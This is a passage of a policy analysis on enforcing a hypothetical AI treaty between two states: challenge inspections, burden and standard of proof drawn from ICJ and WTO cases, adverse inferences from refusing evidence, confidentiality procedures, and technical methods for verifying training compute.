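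Article XII makes the imbalance worse. A party that sees "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take protective actions on its own judgement, if they are necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it should normally try sanctions or the UN Security Council first. Under these rules, the United States could bomb a Chinese data centre without China's consent, though it would need that consent to inspect one. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and a member that took the action could presumably block a finding of misuse.

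The drafters answer that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to set limits. The first point is hard to dispute, but the legal basis is weaker. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and most governments would probably not accept that training a model is one. Parties can promise not to retaliate against each other, but this would not waive the rights of states that never joined.

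Barring the accuser and the accused from the vote, as the chemical convention does, would not be enough. If the United States accused China while the two were the only members, nobody would be left to approve anything. The Council would also have to adopt the other half of the rule, so that inspections go ahead unless members stop them. With *n* members, three quarters of whom must object and two of whom cannot vote, stopping an inspection is possible only if

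*n* − 2 ≥ ¾*n*, that is, *n* ≥ 8.

A smaller Council could never stop an abusive request by one member against another. The annual cap would limit the damage, and an independent official could reject requests that contain no evidence. It is unclear whether the United States and China would sign such a clause. Both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted its inspections, but neither had to fear that inspectors would see the design of its most valuable commercial product.

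### A's complaint before such a council

Suppose A and B enforce their three hypothetical promises through the MIRI procedure instead of a tribunal. A notifies B at noon on 1 June. B must acknowledge the notice by midnight on 2 June and explain itself by 6 June. B repeats its defence that D did two separate runs, and adds that A has misread the satellite images.

If A and B are ordinary parties, the case now depends on the United States and China. They might agree on 8 June to inspect, and the inspection team would then have to get access by 9 June, 84 days before D plans to release its model. Access in June is far better for A than an award in October, after the release. Inspectors could establish how many chips trained a model and for how long.

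They could not decide whether two linked runs count as one, and the Council might answer that question with little regard for the treaty's wording. American and Chinese developers also build new models from earlier ones, so both governments might prefer a reading that does not count such work. Neither government would have to publish its reasons. Either could also refuse the inspection because B buys its chips or hosts its military bases, and A could not appeal.

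Now suppose A and B are the two Council members. B gives the same explanation on 6 June and refuses its consent. A has its satellites and perhaps an informant inside D. It could impose sanctions, but a missing notice would hardly justify protective actions, which require credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. B would deny everything, leaving the two in roughly the same position as Washington and Moscow in 2014.

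A and B would do better to give the compliance body the tasks that need speed and leave the legal ruling to the tribunal in their draft treaty. A challenge inspection would go ahead unless a neutral official, appointed in advance, rejected the request as abusive within 12 hours. The inspectors would report the facts to both states and to the tribunal, and no political vote could block the report. The joint council could still offer help, negotiate a pause or arrange a settlement, but it could not decide whether B had broken the treaty. This would prevent two conflicting rulings, which India had warned of in the dispute over the Indus dams.

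## Proving a breach when the accused party holds the evidence

Before the tribunal can decide whether B broke the treaty, A has to prove what D's chips did between March and May, and D holds nearly all the records. Australia was in a similar position after the intrusion into its Medicare portal, which it learned about only because OpenAI's staff found it in their own files and reported it. A cannot expect the same from D.

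| Evidence | What it could show | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | How many operations each run took, and when | D | D can edit or delete them |
| Chip records, such as job schedules and purchases | Which chips worked on training, and for how long | D, and the seller for purchases | A schedule can label training as customer service |
| Evaluation results | Whether D tested the model it plans to release | D and any outside testers | The tests may concern another version |
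| Internal messages | What D's staff expected, and what they told B's officials | D, and B for messages its officials received | A remark can mislead out of context |
| Model weights | Whether the second model grew out of the first | D | They do not show how much compute D used |
| Electricity records | How hard the site worked | D and its power company | Training and serving customers both use power |
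| Satellite images | The size of the site and signs of activity | A | They show nothing of the calculations inside |

A has only the satellite images. B's government may not have much more, because a private company, D, owns the data centre and keeps the records. If a tribunal orders B to produce D's logs, B can comply only if its own law lets it demand them from D. A gap in B's law would not excuse a failure to produce the logs, but even if the tribunal found that this failure broke a separate duty, it still would not have the logs.

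A may be able to get some evidence without B's help. If the company that sold D its chips has an office in A, A can use its own law to demand the sales records. These would show how many chips D bought but not what D did with them.

### Who must prove what, and how firmly

In a case between states, the party that asserts a fact normally has to prove it, as the International Court of Justice (2007) repeated in Bosnia's case against Serbia. A must therefore prove that D's training exceeded 10^26 operations. If B claims that D used half its chips to serve customers, B has to support that claim. But B can instead give no explanation and argue that A has not proved its case. A loses if the evidence about the size of the run is evenly balanced.

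The accusing party must show that a breach is more likely than not, and the standard of proof determines by how much. Bills (2025) found in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* that the International Court of Justice applies its standards inconsistently and rarely explains its choice. The court generally requires stronger proof for more serious accusations.

| Standard | Where it comes up | What it might require of A |
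|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Bosnia argued for it in its case against Serbia | A run above 10^26 is more likely than not |
| Sufficient or convincing evidence | Many disputes about borders and state responsibility | Reliable evidence of the run's size, with no equally good explanation |
| Conclusive, or clear and convincing, evidence | Disputes about the use of force | Strong evidence from several sources that agree |
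| Fully conclusive evidence | Genocide cases | Hardly any doubt left |

The right-hand column is only a rough translation, since the court has never attached percentages to these words. Bills attributes the variation mainly to the judges' sensitivity to the interests of the states before them, which makes them cautious when the stakes are high. A therefore has a reason to keep its accusation narrow. Failing to send a notice is a fairly modest charge, and a tribunal might accept it on evidence that would not prove a secret state programme to build a weapon. The treaty can also specify the standard of proof so that the two states don't have to argue about it.

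### Why a tribunal cannot search a data centre

A tribunal between states cannot order a search and have the police enforce it, as a domestic judge often can. It has no police, and a state that accepts its jurisdiction does not thereby agree to let its staff search the state's territory. The International Court of Justice can call for documents, but if a party refuses, the Court's statute provides only that "formal note shall be taken". Annex VII of the law of the sea convention is somewhat stronger because it obliges the parties to an arbitration to provide all relevant documents "in accordance with their law", but the arbitrators cannot collect the documents themselves.

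The complainant may not enter the accused party's territory and take the evidence. Britain tried this in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel case, which still provides the main rules on indirect evidence.

On 22 October 1946, mines damaged two British destroyers in Albanian waters near Corfu, killing 44 sailors. According to the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the British navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945 without finding a mine. The navy returned three weeks after the explosions, against Albania's express wishes, and cut 22 recently laid mines from their moorings. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before somebody removed it. The Court held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. It called the alleged right to intervene for this purpose "the manifestation of a policy of force" and reasoned that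 the most powerful states would be the ones to use such a right.

They still relied on the mines to decide who was responsible for the explosions. By analogy, if A hacked D's servers and copied the logs, a tribunal might use the logs as evidence against B and also hold A responsible for the intrusion. The law on hacking is less settled than the law on warships in foreign waters, so A could not be sure of either result.

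### What Britain could prove without a witness

Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines itself, but offered almost no evidence, and Albania had no navy. Britain's main theory was that two Yugoslav ships had laid them in collusion with Albania. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two ships at the port of Sibenik. He said the ships left around 18 October and came back a few days after the explosions.

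The court sent two experts to Sibenik to check Kovacic's account but found his testimony insufficient. He had not seen anyone lay mines off Albania, and he had heard other parts of the story from third parties. The judges wrote that such a grave charge needed "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

Britain won with the more modest argument that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The judges recognised that a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, so they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. They did not presume Albania's knowledge merely because it controlled the waters, and they did not shift the burden of proof to Albania.

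Several facts supported the inference. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers in May. After the minefield was discovered, it protested against the British minesweepers but not against the mines, and it opened no inquiry. The court's experts estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours and had passed about 500 metres from the coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts tested what a lookout could notice. Observers at one of the Albanian posts heard the motor of a blacked-out boat 1,800 metres away and also saw the boat clearly.

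A could build a similar case from chip deliveries, steady power use, the abilities of D's new model and B's refusal to ask D any questions. But Albania's lookouts stood on heights above the channel, whereas B's officials cannot see a training run by looking at a building. Because the duty to notify is strict, A does not need to prove that B knew of the run, but it must prove the run's size. Each of A's facts could also fit two smaller runs and many customers. The judges in 1949 gave special weight to facts that lead "logically to a single conclusion", and A's facts do not yet lead to one.

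Britain also withheld evidence. Albania claimed that the warships had come partly to spy on its coastal defences, and one commander's report referred to orders under the code XCU. When the judges asked for the orders, Britain refused to produce them, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about them. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events suggested, and they found that the October passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty. Britain thus benefited from indirect evidence against Albania but suffered no disadvantage for withholding its own.

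### Serbia's blacked-out minutes

Almost 60 years later, Bosnia had to prove to the International Court of Justice that Serbia was responsible for genocide in the war of 1992–1995. It wanted the full wartime minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, where Yugoslavia's political and military leaders met. Serbia had given them to the United Nations criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia for the trial of former president Slobodan Milošević, but only on condition that parts stayed secret. The tribunal's judges could read the secret passages, according to History News Network's *Court ruled for Serbia in genocide case without seeing full war archive*. Bosnia and the International Court of Justice had copies with those passages blacked out.

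Bosnia twice asked the International Court of Justice to obtain unedited copies of documents that Serbia would provide only with passages blacked out. It also argued that Serbia's refusal meant Serbia should have to disprove its responsibility for the alleged acts. The court denied both requests, observing that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the criminal tribunal's records. It left the burden of proof with Bosnia. Bosnia also suggested that the court could draw its own conclusions from the blacked-out passages, and the court wrote only that it had "not failed to note" this suggestion.

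The court required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, and Bosnia did not meet that standard. ASIL's *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* explains that the court still found Serbia had breached the Convention in other ways.

In his dissent, the court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, criticised the decision not to demand the minutes. Analysts quoted in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* (2007) thought the minutes' absence had seriously affected the outcome. According to a press report reproduced in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*, lawyers involved in the Milošević trial said that Serbia's representatives had openly wanted the cuts to protect the country's case at the International Court of Justice. Excerpts published in Montenegro later in 2007 raised further doubts about the ruling, according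 to an article listed by Balkan Witness.

It is hard to know whether the full minutes would have changed the result. The court accepted that Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army a great deal of money and equipment. Bosnia needed evidence that Serbia had directed the killings or shared the intent behind them, which minutes about budgets and officers' pay might not contain. But the court's reason for not asking for the minutes is unconvincing, because plenty of evidence about other questions does not replace the document that might answer this one. Because the judges never ordered Serbia to produce the minutes, the court had no formal refusal to take note of.

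B could do the same by giving the tribunal D's logs with every figure on chip use blacked out. If the tribunal followed the 2007 judgment, it might respond to A's objection by citing the many satellite images. A treaty could prevent this by requiring the tribunal to order the production of any record that A shows to be relevant and that A cannot get elsewhere.

### Canada's aircraft loans

WTO panels have clearer powers. In a case decided in 1999, Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising exports of regional aircraft. One claim concerned a Canadian export agency's financing of a sale to the airline group ASA. Brazil had to show that the agency had offered better terms than the market, but the terms were not public. Canada refused to disclose them during consultations and refused again when the panel asked.

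Canada said that it did not have to answer the panel's request for information until Brazil had made a *prima facie* case, which means enough evidence to win if the respondent offers no effective rebuttal. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument because a panel may need the information to decide whether such a case exists, and the respondent cannot make that decision for it. Under the rule, members "should respond promptly and fully" to such requests. The Appellate Body read "should" as a duty, because otherwise a party could take control of the fact-finding.

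Canada also argued that the panel's procedures did not protect commercial secrets well enough, although Canada had proposed those procedures itself and the panel had adopted them with one change. Canada also asked the Appellate Body to use them for the appeal.

The Appellate Body confirmed that panels may draw an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party based on its refusal to produce evidence it holds. It described this as ordinary reasoning from the facts, not a punishment. In the *Parker* case of the 1920s, a claims commission of Mexico and the United States had already said it could take account of a government's unexplained failure to produce evidence that only the government held.

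Brazil still lost the point. The panel had thought there was too little other evidence to support the inference. The Appellate Body said it might well have decided differently but did not consider the panel's choice a legal error. Canada had broken its duty to answer, yet Brazil had still not proved the claim that Canada's answer might have supported. Brazil had to bring a second case, which it partly won in 2002.

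A panel may draw the inference but does not have to, which is a problem for A. Canada could reasonably have expected that staying silent would hurt its case less than producing the document.

### A fixed period for questions

Annex V of the WTO's subsidy rules also sets out a procedure for collecting evidence before a panel starts its main work. It applies when a member claims that another member's subsidy has seriously harmed its interests. The members' Dispute Settlement Body appoints a representative to help gather information from the governments, and the process must end within 60 days.

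If the subsidising government does not cooperate, the panel may fill the gaps with the best information otherwise available. It also "should draw adverse inferences", after considering the representative's advice on whether the questions were reasonable. A government that unreasonably withholds evidence that helps its own case ordinarily cannot add it later. This last rule would be useful against B, which might otherwise wait to see how strong A's case is before choosing which of D's logs to release.

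In the European Union's complaint about American subsidies to Boeing, no Annex V process took place because the United States did not agree to start one. *Procedures under Annex V to the SCM Agreement* (2017) records that the European Union challenged this on appeal. In 2012 the Appellate Body held that the process begins automatically once the complainant has asked for it and members have set up a panel.

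Newer trade agreements have borrowed the idea. The one between the United Kingdom and New Zealand has a similar procedure for disputes about state-owned companies in *Annex 19B* (2022). The parties exchange two rounds of questions directly and can mark answers as confidential. At full length, this takes 90 days:

15 (questions) + 30 (answers) + 15 (follow-up questions) + 30 (answers) = 90 days

In A's case, that would use up all the time allowed for the tribunal's award. A single round, with 5 days for questions and 10 for answers, would be more realistic because D's records are digital and there are few relevant questions.

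### How much a refusal proves

These rules leave open how strong an inference from silence should be. The following illustration uses invented percentages.

In 100 hypothetical disputes, the other evidence makes a breach as likely as not, so 50 respondents are guilty and 50 are innocent. The tribunal asks each respondent for its developer's logs. If 90 per cent of the guilty respondents refuse, and 60 per cent of the innocent ones refuse because the logs contain trade secrets, the tribunal receives 45 refusals from guilty respondents and 30 from innocent ones.

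probability of breach after a refusal = 45 ÷ (45 + 30) = 60 per cent

The refusal has raised the probability by only ten points. If the tribunal treated every refusal as proof, it would wrongly condemn 30 respondents.

Now suppose the tribunal offers an inspection that lets it answer its question without exposing the trade secrets. Guilty respondents still refuse 90 per cent of the time, but innocent ones refuse only 10 per cent, or in 5 cases.

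probability of breach after a refusal = 45 ÷ (45 + 5) = 90 per cent

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which for this purpose says:

odds of breach after a refusal = odds before × (share of guilty who refuse ÷ share of innocent who refuse)

The last fraction is 1.5 when disclosure is dangerous and 9 when it is safe. A and B can therefore make a refusal much stronger evidence of a breach by making disclosure safe, which removes the honest reasons to refuse. A harsh penalty for refusing would be less useful if disclosure remained dangerous, because many innocent states might accept the penalty rather than disclose.

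Nobody has reliable figures for how often guilty and innocent states refuse, so it is worth changing the assumptions.

| Situation | Before | Guilty who refuse | Innocent who refuse | After a refusal | After an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure exposes secrets | 50% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Safe inspection | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Safe inspection, weak initial evidence | 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
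| Innocent parties still distrust the inspectors | 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Guilty parties often accept and forge the records | 50% | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Military site where everyone refuses | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The final column gives the probability once a party has agreed, before anyone has examined what it provides.

How much a refusal proves depends heavily on the strength of the initial evidence. If that evidence is weak, there is still a 31 per cent chance that B is innocent even after it refuses a safe inspection. A should therefore have to present some evidence before the tribunal orders anything. Otherwise, A could accuse B at random and wait for a refusal.

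Forgery is a more serious complication. If guilty parties expect a refusal to count heavily against them, more of them will accept inspection and hand over false logs. If the inspection cannot detect false records, a party's acceptance will mislead the tribunal.

The tribunal must also avoid counting the same fact twice. Suppose A became suspicious of D's site mainly because soldiers guarded it. If D does secret but lawful military work there, that explains both the guards and the refusal, so the refusal adds little evidence of a breach.

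Even under favourable assumptions, a refusal to hand over evidence would hardly meet the strictest standard of proof on its own. If a tribunal starts out 50 per cent confident that there was a breach, and guilty parties refuse 90 per cent of the time, a refusal raises its confidence to 95 per cent only if fewer than 5 per cent of innocent parties would also refuse. An inference from refusal may be enough to establish a missing notice, but a tribunal should want more evidence before it finds that B's government ran a secret weapons project.

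### When the accuser has secrets of its own

A may also have evidence it does not want to show, as the United States did in its missile dispute with Russia. A might, for example, have intercepted a message in which D's chief engineer gives the size of the run. If A shows the message to B, D will change how its staff communicate. If the information came from an employee instead, that person could go to prison.

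Judges have good reasons to distrust a summary of such evidence. In 2007 the International Court of Justice repeated that it is cautious about material prepared specially for a case or coming from a single source. It prefers contemporaneous evidence from people with direct knowledge, gives particular attention to a state's reliable admissions against its own interest, and values testimony that has survived cross-examination. A's two-page summary from its intelligence service would have none of these strengths.

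Caution is also sensible because intelligence services make mistakes. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. A major source was an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted making up the story.

A could use its intelligence to tell inspectors where to look instead of submitting it as evidence. If it named a hall and a week in April, the inspectors could check the records for that week, and their findings would be evidence that both sides could examine. A would not have to explain how it knew, though B might work out the source if the hint were too precise.

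Alternatively, A could show the original to the tribunal alone. This is faster, but B could not point out a mistranslation or a forgery. British courts reduce a similar problem with special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and challenge it for the excluded party. They generally cannot take instructions from that party after seeing the evidence, which limits how well they can challenge it. In a dispute between A and B, the advocate would also have to come from a country both trusted. Even then, many governments would refuse to share their best intelligence.

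The simplest rule is that A may not rely on intelligence that no independent person can test, though A can still act on it politically. Annex V treats all parties equally on ordinary evidence, since its adverse inferences apply to non-cooperation by "any party".

### Whistleblowers, power meters and satellites

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI: security features in the chips, devices that monitor data traffic between chips, sensors that measure physical signs such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. They expect that cheaters could get round the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress, whereas programmes for whistleblowers and interviews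 could start with little preparation.

A tribunal would weigh these sources partly by whether the other side can question them. An engineer at D who launched the training run, kept the job schedule and agrees to testify would help A more than a large set of satellite images. An employee who only heard about the run from colleagues would be in much the same position as Kovacic when he repeated what others had told him. B would probably argue that a disgruntled employee had forged the schedule, so the tribunal would want to compare it with other records.

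Baker and colleagues think a whistleblower programme's success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A secret run on 50,000 chips needs people to operate the site, prepare the data and fix failures, which gives A several potential witnesses. But B could prosecute them for revealing state or trade secrets. The treaty would have to oblige both states to let people report confidentially to a joint office, about possible violations only, and to protect those who do. A government willing to hide a large run might also ignore its duty to protect witnesses, so the office should help them leave the country.

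Electricity records can support such testimony. Large training runs keep thousands of chips working in step, while the load from serving customers often rises and falls with the time of day, so a detailed power record may suggest which kind of work took place. A's estimates from outside the site are too coarse for this, and D could blur the pattern by giving idle chips meaningless work. Still, if an engineer's schedule listed a two-day interruption in April and the power company's meter recorded a sharp drop on the same two days, B could not easily claim that the schedule was forged.

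These items could meet the 1949 test better together than any one could alone. The power record would show steady work, the purchase records would show how many chips there were, and the engineer's schedule would rule out the explanation that customers had used most of them. The tribunal would then have facts pointing to one conclusion.

### What A and B could write into the treaty

The treaty can reduce A's dependence on spies and informants in three main ways.

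| Remedy | What it does for A | Danger for an honest respondent | How a dishonest one can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep records | Makes a missing log a breach in itself | Cost, and more secret files for thieves to steal | Keep false records from the start |
| Shifted burden of proof | Makes B explain what the chips did | It may be unable to prove that a run did not happen | Offer a plausible account that nobody can check |
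| Automatic consequence of refusal | Removes the judges' option to ignore silence | It may lose a case because it protected real secrets | Accept, then delay or forge |

These measures work better together. Shifting the burden of proof to D is fairer if D had to keep the records that would clear it, and penalizing a refusal is fairer if D has a safe way to comply. Baker and colleagues describe two ways a treaty can treat a refusal. It can presume that the refusal indicates a substantive violation, as they say happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or it can make the refusal a procedural violation of its own. A procedural finding is easier to justify because it requires no guess about what D did, but by itself it would not establish that B owed a notice.

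The following invented clause uses both:

1. Each party shall require developers to keep job schedules, chip-hour records and training logs for three years at every site whose chips could together perform more than 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at peak speed. Every week, developers shall send a digital fingerprint of these records to a joint registry.
2. Each party shall give its regulator the legal power to obtain the records. It shall produce any that the tribunal orders within 10 days.
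3. If the complainant shows that such a site ran at or near full power for 60 days, and the respondent gave no notice of a large training run, the respondent must show how the developer used the chips.
4. A party that objects to producing a record must accept an inspection that the tribunal has found safe for unrelated secrets. Refusing that inspection is a breach of this treaty.
5. After such a refusal, the tribunal shall presume that the record would have supported the complainant on the specific question asked. The respondent may rebut this with other evidence.
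6. A party may not rely on intelligence that it does not allow the tribunal or a neutral expert to test.

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but any later change to the file produces a different code. If D rewrote its March logs in June, the registry would notice a mismatch. The fingerprint would not show whether D had already falsified the logs in March, so the tribunal would still need power records or witnesses to check them against.

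The burden shifts to B only after A has established facts that it can realistically find out. D's site has enough chips, and A's satellite images and electricity estimates suggest it ran at full load for 90 days. B could answer with schedules showing which chips served customers, so it would not have to prove a negative without records. The 60-day trigger will miss some violations, such as a large run spread over a year at half power.

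Paragraph 5 limits the presumption to the question the tribunal asked. If B refuses an inspection meant to measure D's training compute, the tribunal presumes that the compute exceeded the threshold, but not that B's ministers ordered the run or that the model is dangerous. In the illustration with safe inspections, one refusal in ten came from an innocent respondent. That error rate may be tolerable for an order to send a notice and test the model, but it is far too high to justify an attack on a data centre.

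Under the arbitration clause's timetable, the tribunal would be in place by 13 July. If it ordered B on 15 July to produce the logs, B would have to do so by 25 July, 38 days before D plans to release its model. B would probably object that the logs contain D's training methods. Paragraph 4 would then help A only if the tribunal could offer an inspection that measured the run without revealing those methods.

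## Inspecting models and data centres without exposing secrets

B may well be sincere in objecting that the logs would reveal D's training methods. An inspector with free access to D's site could learn four kinds of secret, and each can leak in a different way.

The model's weights are the most valuable secret, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training and can try to remove its safeguards. But a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which is far too much to copy by hand. Training methods are easier to take, because the trick that saved D a tenth of its compute may fit into one sentence that an inspector can remember. Customer data belongs to people outside the dispute, and privacy law may forbid D from showing it. Military work may be so sensitive that B's army wants to hide even the fact that it rents chips from D.

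Rules about machines and cables can therefore protect the weights, but to protect the methods, A and B have to consider who the inspectors are and whom they work for afterwards.

### Reading rooms in the aircraft disputes

Trade lawyers faced a similar problem when the United States and the European Union accused each other of illegally subsidising Boeing and Airbus. To prove that Boeing had lost sales because of the subsidies, the United States needed aircraft prices that neither manufacturer wanted the other to see. In July 2012 the panel reviewing Europe's compliance adopted procedures with two levels of secrecy, which the WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* sets out in full.

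| | Business confidential information | Highly sensitive business information |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it leaked | Harm to the company | Exceptional harm to the company |
| Examples | Loan terms, most of a launch aid contract | Actual aircraft prices, sales campaigns, production costs |
| Who could read it | Approved officials and outside advisers, and up to five people from each third party | At most 30 officials and 20 outside advisers on each side, and nobody from a third party |
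| Where | Locked rooms at listed offices | A locked room in the owner's diplomatic mission on the reader's territory, or a safe room at the WTO |
| Machines | Secure email allowed | Computers and printers without any network connection |
| What a reader could take out | Numbered copies, only for submission to the panel | Handwritten notes and aggregated figures |
| After the case | Return or destroy the documents | The same, and destroy the computers' hard drives |

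In the WTO dispute over aircraft subsidies, European lawyers who wanted to read Boeing's most sensitive figures went to the American mission in Brussels between nine and five, left their phones outside and signed a log. Outside advisers could not work for an aircraft manufacturer, a supplier or an airline, although independent law firms that represented Boeing or Airbus could qualify. The panel could base its conclusions on secret figures but could not publish them, and neither side could classify a legal conclusion as secret.

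Arguments about secrecy continued under these procedures. In 2013 the European Union complained that the United States had broken the rules and gained unauthorised access to European information, and the panel had to rule on both complaints. Lawyers also make mistakes with the markings. The public version of an American submission in the Boeing case, USTR's *United States* (2017), carries a note that the government revised its brackets 13 days after the original date. Governments still kept the two levels. A later panel on American tax breaks for aircraft production adopted its own version, according to the contents of WTO's *United States*.

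A and B could use these rules almost unchanged for D's contracts, job schedules and internal messages. They would need to tighten the rule that let a party either lower a classification the panel thought too strict or withdraw the information. D's logs are the only direct record of the run, so if B withdraws them, it should face the adverse inference that their treaty attaches to a refusal.

Reading rooms are less useful for inspecting the model itself, because a person learns nothing from reading a trillion numbers. An inspector has to run a calculation on them, so the tribunal needs rules for what the calculation is allowed to reveal.

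### Covering equipment and narrowing the question

The Chemical Weapons Convention helps protect secrets that inspectors could see just by walking through a building. Its managed access rules let the inspected state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off its computers. The state can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that the tests do not reveal a company's other ingredients.

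A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way, so it cannot end the inquiry simply by covering a machine. If it keeps inspectors out of a laboratory, for instance, it might let them test the laboratory's waste water. Governments have practised managed access in exercises, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how managed access would work with a host that has something to hide.

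The missile inspections under the INF Treaty lasted longer and are better proven. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. They could X-ray part of a missile's container to measure one stage of the missile inside, which was enough to distinguish a permitted missile from a banned one without seeing the whole design.

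The same approach would suit D if the tribunal asked only whether D's training exceeded the threshold. But the permission to log off computers would have to be removed, because inspectors go to a data centre to examine its computers.

A and B also have to decide whose inspectors to send. Among the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, the states inspect each other in 95 per cent of the bilateral ones, while the multilateral ones rely on an institution's inspectors almost half the time. American inspectors in Votkinsk could not build a better missile from what they saw, but an engineer from A who examines D's training code could immediately use that knowledge to help A's developers. Inspectors from third countries therefore make more sense here, even though the treaty has only two parties.

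Finding suitable inspectors will be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. Barring inspectors from joining a developer for two years after a visit would protect D's methods, but few good engineers would accept that restriction without compensation.

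### Experts on the developer's premises

Companies that sue each other over AI systems have the same worries about disclosure. According to Mondaq, a US court recently ordered OpenAI to hand over a disputed training dataset but required the other side to keep it under seal. Private arbitration rules are meant to avoid handing anything over.

Under the AI dispute rules of JAMS (2024), an American company that administers arbitrations, the party that owns a system makes it available to one or more experts in a secured environment set up by that party. This rule covers hardware, software, models and training data. The experts may not transmit or remove anything. If both parties ask, the arbitrator appoints the experts, preferably from JAMS' own list, and they answer the arbitrator's questions in a written report and at the hearing.

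This works for two companies that a court could punish for cheating, but two details would cause trouble between A and B. The owner builds the environment, so D could install a smaller model or edited logs there, and the experts would have no independent way to notice. A neutral expert also requires a joint request, which B could refuse to make. The timetable is also too long for A. Fact-gathering may take 75 days after the first procedural meeting and the hearing may start 60 days later, while A and B's tribunal has 90 days for the entire case.

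B might also argue that trade law protects D's source code. Other agreements have clauses like the USMCA's, but with different exceptions.

| Agreement | Protection | Exception relevant to an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries | No access to source code as a condition of selling or using mass-market software | Software for critical infrastructure falls outside the clause, but it has no express exception for investigations |
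| USMCA | The same, extended to algorithms expressed in the code | A regulator or court may demand code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure |
| EU–UK trade agreement | No transfer of, or access to, source code | Courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect users' safety online may require it |

B's argument would be weak under any of the three. These clauses stop a government from demanding the code of another party's companies. D is B's own company, so B can order it to open its code without breaching them. The clauses would matter if A demanded the code as a condition for selling D's model in A. A and B could remove the remaining doubt by adding one sentence to the safety treaty saying that an inspection under it does not breach their trade agreements.

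### What the technical methods could prove

Researchers have designed methods to check a computation without reading it, usually for a state that wants to monitor a data centre from now on. But A needs to know what D's chips did between March and May, and equipment installed later cannot help.

| Method | What it could prove to a tribunal | Readiness | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips, with seals and cameras | How many chips the site has, and whether they stay there | Possible now, if the state grants access | What the chips calculated |
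| Interviews and confidential reports by staff | What employees did and knew, including months ago | Possible now | Anything that loyal staff manage to hide |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the site's total activity | Meters exist, but the analysis is unsolved | Which program ran, or anything before installation |
| Network taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs new devices that both sides have examined | Anything before installation |
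| Security features in the chips | Which program ran, and on which model | In some recent chips, but years from wide and trusted use | Work on older chips, or on chips that a state has tampered with |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the chips can serve customers but cannot efficiently train a large model together | Needs small changes to existing equipment | What happened before the change |
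| Re-running samples of the logged work | Whether a recorded step of training really gives the recorded result | Needs computers that both sides trust | Training that D never logged |
| Sealed evaluation | That one particular model got one particular score | Simple versions exist | Whether the test measured the danger |

The last method would help with the promise to test D's model before release. A wants to keep its test questions secret so that D can't train the model on the answers, and D wants to keep its weights secret. With confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, both sides read and approve a short program. The chip then runs it on the hidden model and questions and reveals only the score. If the chip also reports a digital fingerprint of the weights, A can later check whether D released the tested model.

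The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that some states could probably break this secrecy. Scher and Thiergart have the same doubt about existing chips. This is a problem for both sides, because the most likely attacker in a dispute between states is a state. B might break into the sealed part of the chip to read A's questions, and A might do so to copy the weights.

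Estimates of when better tools will arrive vary widely. The Scientific Advisory Board reports that some experts on verification built into hardware think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say they think states cannot verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort, even if developers learn to spread a training run over many small sites. One of their schemes relies on a data centre, checked by both sides, that can run private computations for them.

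The Scientific Advisory Board seems to disagree with them about the present, because it lists the division of compute between training and serving customers as something states could verify now or soon. The disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about trust. An auditor with the developer's cooperation can establish that division from the developer's records, but a rival state has to assume that the developer may have prepared the records to deceive it.

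Baker and colleagues ask for pilot programmes and for teams that try to cheat the devices, in order to find weak points in the technical methods. Until such teams have tried and failed, a tribunal would be wise to treat a sensor's reading as only one piece of evidence among several.

### How much D can keep secret

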